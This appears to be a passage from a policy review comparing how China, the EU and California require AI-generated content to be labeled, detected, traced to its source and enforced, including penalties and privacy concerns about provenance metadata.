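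Rednote says it dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026. Over 800,000 of them were accounts that AI operated automatically, which is a different problem from a missing label. Nearly 150,000 were AI-generated fake posts, or about 1,250 a day on a platform that receives more than nine million posts daily. The share Rednote catches cannot be calculated from these figures without knowing how many of those nine million posts are AI-generated.

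Qian attributes Rednote's effort to commercial motives. The platform depends on people feeling that they are talking to other people, and automated accounts undermine that feeling. A platform that earns its money from traffic alone might tolerate more synthetic content. This is a plausible hypothesis, but the review does not test it by comparing detection rates between platforms.

Some content lawfully reaches platforms without a visible label. Dreamina, an image and video generator from ByteDance, puts visible labels on free users' output but not on paying subscribers' output. Dramart, a ByteDance service for short videos, also offers unlabeled output but explains the legal requirements to users who choose it. Article 9 of the Measures permits unlabeled output and does not regulate its price. Since the hidden mark stays in the file, a platform should still be able to detect a subscriber's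 image and add its own notice. If the metadata has been lost, the notice depends on the user disclosing that the image is AI-generated or the platform's detector identifying it.

Platforms also mistake human work for AI output. Rednote and Weibo users complain that platforms have flagged posts they wrote themselves, often following popular templates. Digital artists find "may contain AI" notices on their own work, and some now livestream as they draw to prove that they made it. Qian did not verify each complaint. The Measures contain no appeal procedure for people whose work is wrongly flagged. Qian also suggests that wrong flags encourage people to look for ways around detection, which makes detection less accurate.

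Better software will not easily solve both problems. Qian reports that commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but only 55% on authentic images that AI had partly edited. If those scores measure accuracy on an even mix of real and edited pictures, 55% is barely better than chance. The review does not link the figures to the detectors that Rednote or WeChat use, but the scores suggest that a detector would have much more trouble with a real marathon photograph in which AI had replaced one runner than with the wholly invented race. Detectors can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from AI models that are new to them.

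Even a good detector would make many mistakes on a platform with millions of daily posts. Suppose that a tenth of Rednote's nine million daily posts were unmarked AI content, and that a detector caught 91% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of human posts. Only the nine million is a real figure. The detector would miss 81,000 AI posts a day and flag 405,000 human ones, so about a third of its notices would be wrong. When most posts are human, even a small error rate on them produces many false accusations, and a more cautious detector would let more AI content through.

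Rednote says it has a large team of human reviewers to catch what its software misses. No binding Chinese standard specifies how accurate the software and reviewers must be together. GB 45438-2025 sets the height of a label as a percentage of the image but doesn't set a detection rate, and the regulator's guidance on detection is vague and non-binding. The EU Code addresses error rates and false positives but sets no numerical limits.

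## What the marks are used for and how the rules are enforced

Suppose the user in Shanghai posts the marathon picture with an invented caption saying that several runners died in the heat. Readers need to know that AI made the picture, and a visible label tells them so. The police will want to know who made it, which the label doesn't show, but a hidden mark with a file number could help them find out.

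### Stated purposes

Chinese officials want the marks both to inform users and to help trace content to its source. Article 1 of the Measures lists only general aims, such as the healthy development of AI and the public interest. The internet regulator was more specific in its answers to reporters, which Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* translates. It said that labels should help users recognise false information, and that the rules as a whole should establish what AI has generated, "who generated it" and where it came from. Yu Yonghe, who heads the regulator's network technology bureau, discussed the same issues in a signed article in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

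Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024) described the first draft as a way to protect "national security and public interests". Article 1 of the final Measures leaves out national security. The omission probably changes little, because the Measures are based on the Cybersecurity Law, whose aims include national security.

The EU shares the aim of helping people recognise fakes. In its guidelines, the European Commission draws on recitals 132 to 136 of the AI Act to list the risks that Article 50 should reduce: impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud. It also mentions harm to democratic processes and to trust in society. The Commission takes the opposite position from the Chinese regulator on tracing, saying that the marking duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content".

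California's Act has no clause stating its purpose. In a press release, Senator Josh Becker presents it as protection for voters and consumers, citing impersonated candidates and scammers who clone the voices of people's relatives. Such scams cost Americans more than $1 billion a year.

Jin Bo, deputy director of a research institute under China's Ministry of Public Security, has argued that labeling is an international norm. Jin cited the EU's AI Act, an Australian government consultation, American proposals and a British bill, and said they all reflected a shift from reviewing content after publication to controlling risks when AI generates it. This evidence was mostly weak when the Measures came out in March 2025, because only the AI Act was law and its Article 50 would not apply for well over another year.

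The argument has looked stronger since August 2026, when binding duties began in both the EU and California, but the governments still agree less than it implies. The EU now requires AI content to be marked when it is generated, but has not made the marks part of content review. Under the Commission's guidelines, a platform assessing whether a picture is illegal should disregard any AI label on it.

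### Tracing the person behind a picture

In Shanghai, the police would normally start with the account that posted the picture. The Cybersecurity Law requires online services to verify the identity of users who publish, so Rednote should already know who the user is, with or without an AI mark. The hidden mark becomes useful when someone other than the poster made the picture, for instance after it has passed through several accounts. An investigator with an intact copy could then take three steps:

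1. Read the provider's name or code and the file's number in the AIGC metadata field.
2. Ask the provider which account generated the file. Article 12 of the Measures tells service providers to share more labeling information to help prevent and combat crime, and the Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to give the police technical support.
3. Look up who holds the account. The deep synthesis provisions require providers to verify users' identities, for example through a mobile phone or identity card number.

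The second step depends on the provider's logs. Under Article 9 of the Measures, a provider that supplies a picture without a visible label must keep logs, including information about who received it, for at least six months. The Measures contain no such rule for ordinary, labeled output, although *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* interprets the logging duty as covering everything a provider generates. The Cybersecurity Law also requires operators to keep network logs for six months, but these need not record which account produced which file number. Tracing is therefore most reliable for people who asked for output without a visible label. The stricter logging rule for those pictures makes sense because they are the most likely to deceive someone.

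Taking a screenshot removes the field, so the picture can no longer be traced through it. Because the field is unsigned, someone could also mislead the police by copying the number from a stranger's picture into a fake, which would make the stranger look responsible. A provider that kept a digital fingerprint of each picture could clear the stranger, but the Measures do not require providers to keep one.

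In Paris, the police could use the marks to identify the provider whose system made the picture, but could not trace it any further. Signatories to the EU Code, published by the European Commission, must give law enforcement free and unlimited use of their detection tools. The Code does not call for a file number, and it encourages signatories to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata. Logging is optional, but signatories that choose it may log only the output, must give users control over what is stored and for how long, and must respect the protection of journalists' sources.

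The EU's marking rules do not require providers to keep account records or share them. A provider may still hold such records for billing or security, and a court could order it to hand them over.

California's hidden mark, like China's, names the provider and contains a unique identifier. A provider that matched identifiers to accounts could trace a user as easily as a Chinese provider could. The California Legislature mainly restricted what people other than the provider can learn. The original Act bars the public checking tool from showing "personal provenance data", which includes any unique information about a device, system or service that someone could reasonably link to a particular user. On a strict reading, that definition could cover the compulsory identifier if the provider keeps a list matching identifiers to accounts.

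The Act does not require such a list. It also does not require providers to verify users' identities or share data from the marks with the police, who would have to use ordinary legal powers such as a warrant.

AB 853 weakened the privacy rule in 2025 by excluding information inside a digital signature from the definition of personal provenance data. This matters little for an AI generator, whose signature names a company, but a photographer might sign with a personal certificate. SB 1000 has since rewritten the rule on what checking tools may reveal, so photographers would need to check the current definition before relying on it. Becker's press release is ambiguous on this point. It says people will learn "in many cases, who created" a piece of content, which is accurate if "who" means a company but conflicts with the Act's own protections if it means a person.

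### Penalties

A provider or deployer that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A magazine with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000 for leaving the label off its marathon picture, while a provider with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

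National market surveillance authorities handle much of the enforcement, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, including a competitor. If a company has kept its commitments under a code that the Commission considers adequate, the authorities may take that into account when they set a fine.

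In California, the Act as amended by AB 853 sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for the penalty, but the Act does not let deceived viewers do so. A single violation that continued for a year would cost $1.825 million (365 × $5,000), a small sum for a large provider. The Act does not specify whether each unmarked picture is a separate violation. If it is, a million unmarked pictures could in theory cost a provider $5 billion.

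The duties in the EU and California are only a few months old, so the maximum penalties are better evidence of how seriously legislators took the rules than of how authorities will apply them.

The Chinese Measures set no fines of their own. Article 13 leaves violations to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, which must apply other laws.

### Whom the Chinese authorities have punished

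China has a longer enforcement record, but most published figures combine missing labels with other offences. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, for example, cites a campaign that cleared 960,000 items in two months. The campaign began in April 2025, and Jiang (2025) reported the total that June in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*. Both dates fall before the Measures took effect, so the figure cannot show how the authorities enforce them.

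The campaign covered content without required labels, which the older deep synthesis provisions already prohibited in some cases, as well as deepfakes and cloned voices. In Shanghai, its targets included tools that undress people in photographs and AI services that had not registered with the authorities, according to TechNode (2025). The totals are not comparable with one another. Platforms in Zhejiang province alone intercepted 25.5 million items, more than 26 times the national figure, probably because they also counted users' queries.

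The first major action under the Measures came in February 2026, when the authorities penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes the action as a response to missing labels, but TechNode (2026) also lists fabricated stories and the impersonation of public figures among the violations. The totals do not show whether an account that posted an unlabeled story about an invented disaster would have avoided a penalty by labeling it. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) later gives a number of accounts about seven times as high, but it is a machine-written summary and weak evidence.

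In the clearest example of enforcement over labels alone, the regulator announced on 28 April 2026 that it had punished three services for failing to label AI content properly. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) identifies them as the video editor Jianying, the chatbot app Cat Box and the image and video generator Dreamina, all owned by ByteDance. The sanctions were mild. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists regulatory inquiries, orders to correct the problem, warnings and unspecified penalties for the individuals responsible, but no fines.

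A much larger campaign followed in 2026. By early September the authorities had removed 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that infringes on minors' rights. It also covered labeling, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, and the regulator reported that chatbot companies had stepped up their compliance with the labeling rules. The totals do not show how many items were removed only for lacking a label.

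The regulator deals mainly with providers and platforms, while the Ministry of Public Security pursues individuals who use AI to spread fake news. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes this division but finds it unclear how the two bodies refer cases to each other. The regulator also acts against services that remove labels, although people can still buy such services on the shopping site Taobao or find free removal tools on GitHub.

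In the police cases, the offence is usually spreading a rumor, which a label would not necessarily excuse. In March 2025, almost six months before the Measures took effect, police announced an eight-day detention for a man surnamed Xu, who had used AI to write a false story about a celebrity's gambling losses. In November 2026, police published ten more cases, including one in which they took criminal measures against a man who had faked a video of a glass-bottomed bridge collapsing, according to Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026).

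Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports that police in Yangzhou acted against a man who had falsely claimed that a company's video was AI-generated. The video was genuine, so he had no AI content to label. Similarly, the user in Shanghai could label the marathon picture correctly and still face punishment for inventing the deaths in the caption.

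### Protection from deception or control of content?

China has the same problem with fakes as other countries. During the National Day holiday in October 2024, people spread videos that used a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the chief executive of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, to complain about traffic jams and holiday schedules and hurl insults. The videos drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs, and Lei complained about such abuse during the National People's Congress the following March. Ordinary people can cause confusion too. After Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated video of a "new Maybach", old friends rang to ask for loans, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). A visible label, like the EU icon, would have shown them that the video was AI-generated.

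The design of the Chinese marks also suggests that surveillance is not their main purpose. The regulator left watermarks optional, explaining that they were technically difficult and could raise companies' costs. A government that mainly wanted to trace every picture would be unlikely to accept a mark that disappears in a screenshot. China also didn't need AI labels to control speech, since it already had identity checks and punishments for rumors.

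But even a weak tracing system can identify people who don't try to evade it, and Chinese regulators are looking for much more than fraud. In April 2026 they began a campaign that also targeted "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic, harmful values or distorted cultural narratives (Xinhua, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026). In June they penalised accounts for AI-generated false military information that regulators said had damaged the military's image (Jiang, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*, 2026). An earlier holiday campaign had listed AI misuse alongside the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments" (Jiang, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*, 2026).

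China's labeling rules now cover more than AI content. MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026) reports six compulsory categories, including one for fictionalised content, and videos must be labeled before publication. Labeling fiction can protect viewers from deception, but the requirement also makes every uploader classify their videos for a platform that must remove forbidden material.

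These campaigns are good evidence that the authorities police opinion and taste as well as deception, but weaker evidence about what the marks are for, because the reports do not describe anyone using a file number to find a critic. The regulator's stated wish to know who generated a file and Article 12, which links labeling information to fighting crime, are stronger evidence that the marks have a different purpose in China. Neither has an equivalent in the EU's marking rules or California's Act. The visible labels, by contrast, seem to serve much the same purpose in China and the EU.

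Western provenance systems can create similar dangers. Human-rights groups such as WITNESS, which helps people document abuses on video, have warned that systems like C2PA could expose journalists and dissidents. The risk is greatest with real photographs. From 2028, California's AB 853 requires new cameras and phones sold in the state to embed a hidden mark by default and to let users include details including the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date. If only one person at a protest was filming from a particular balcony, the time and the phone model might be enough to identify them. Any government that obtained the file could use this data.

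Defenders of C2PA can reply that the standard does not require a person's name and that photographers can strip the metadata before they publish. California's ban on stripping provenance data applies to large platforms, not to photographers. But as more photographs carry this data, editors and viewers could start to distrust those without it.
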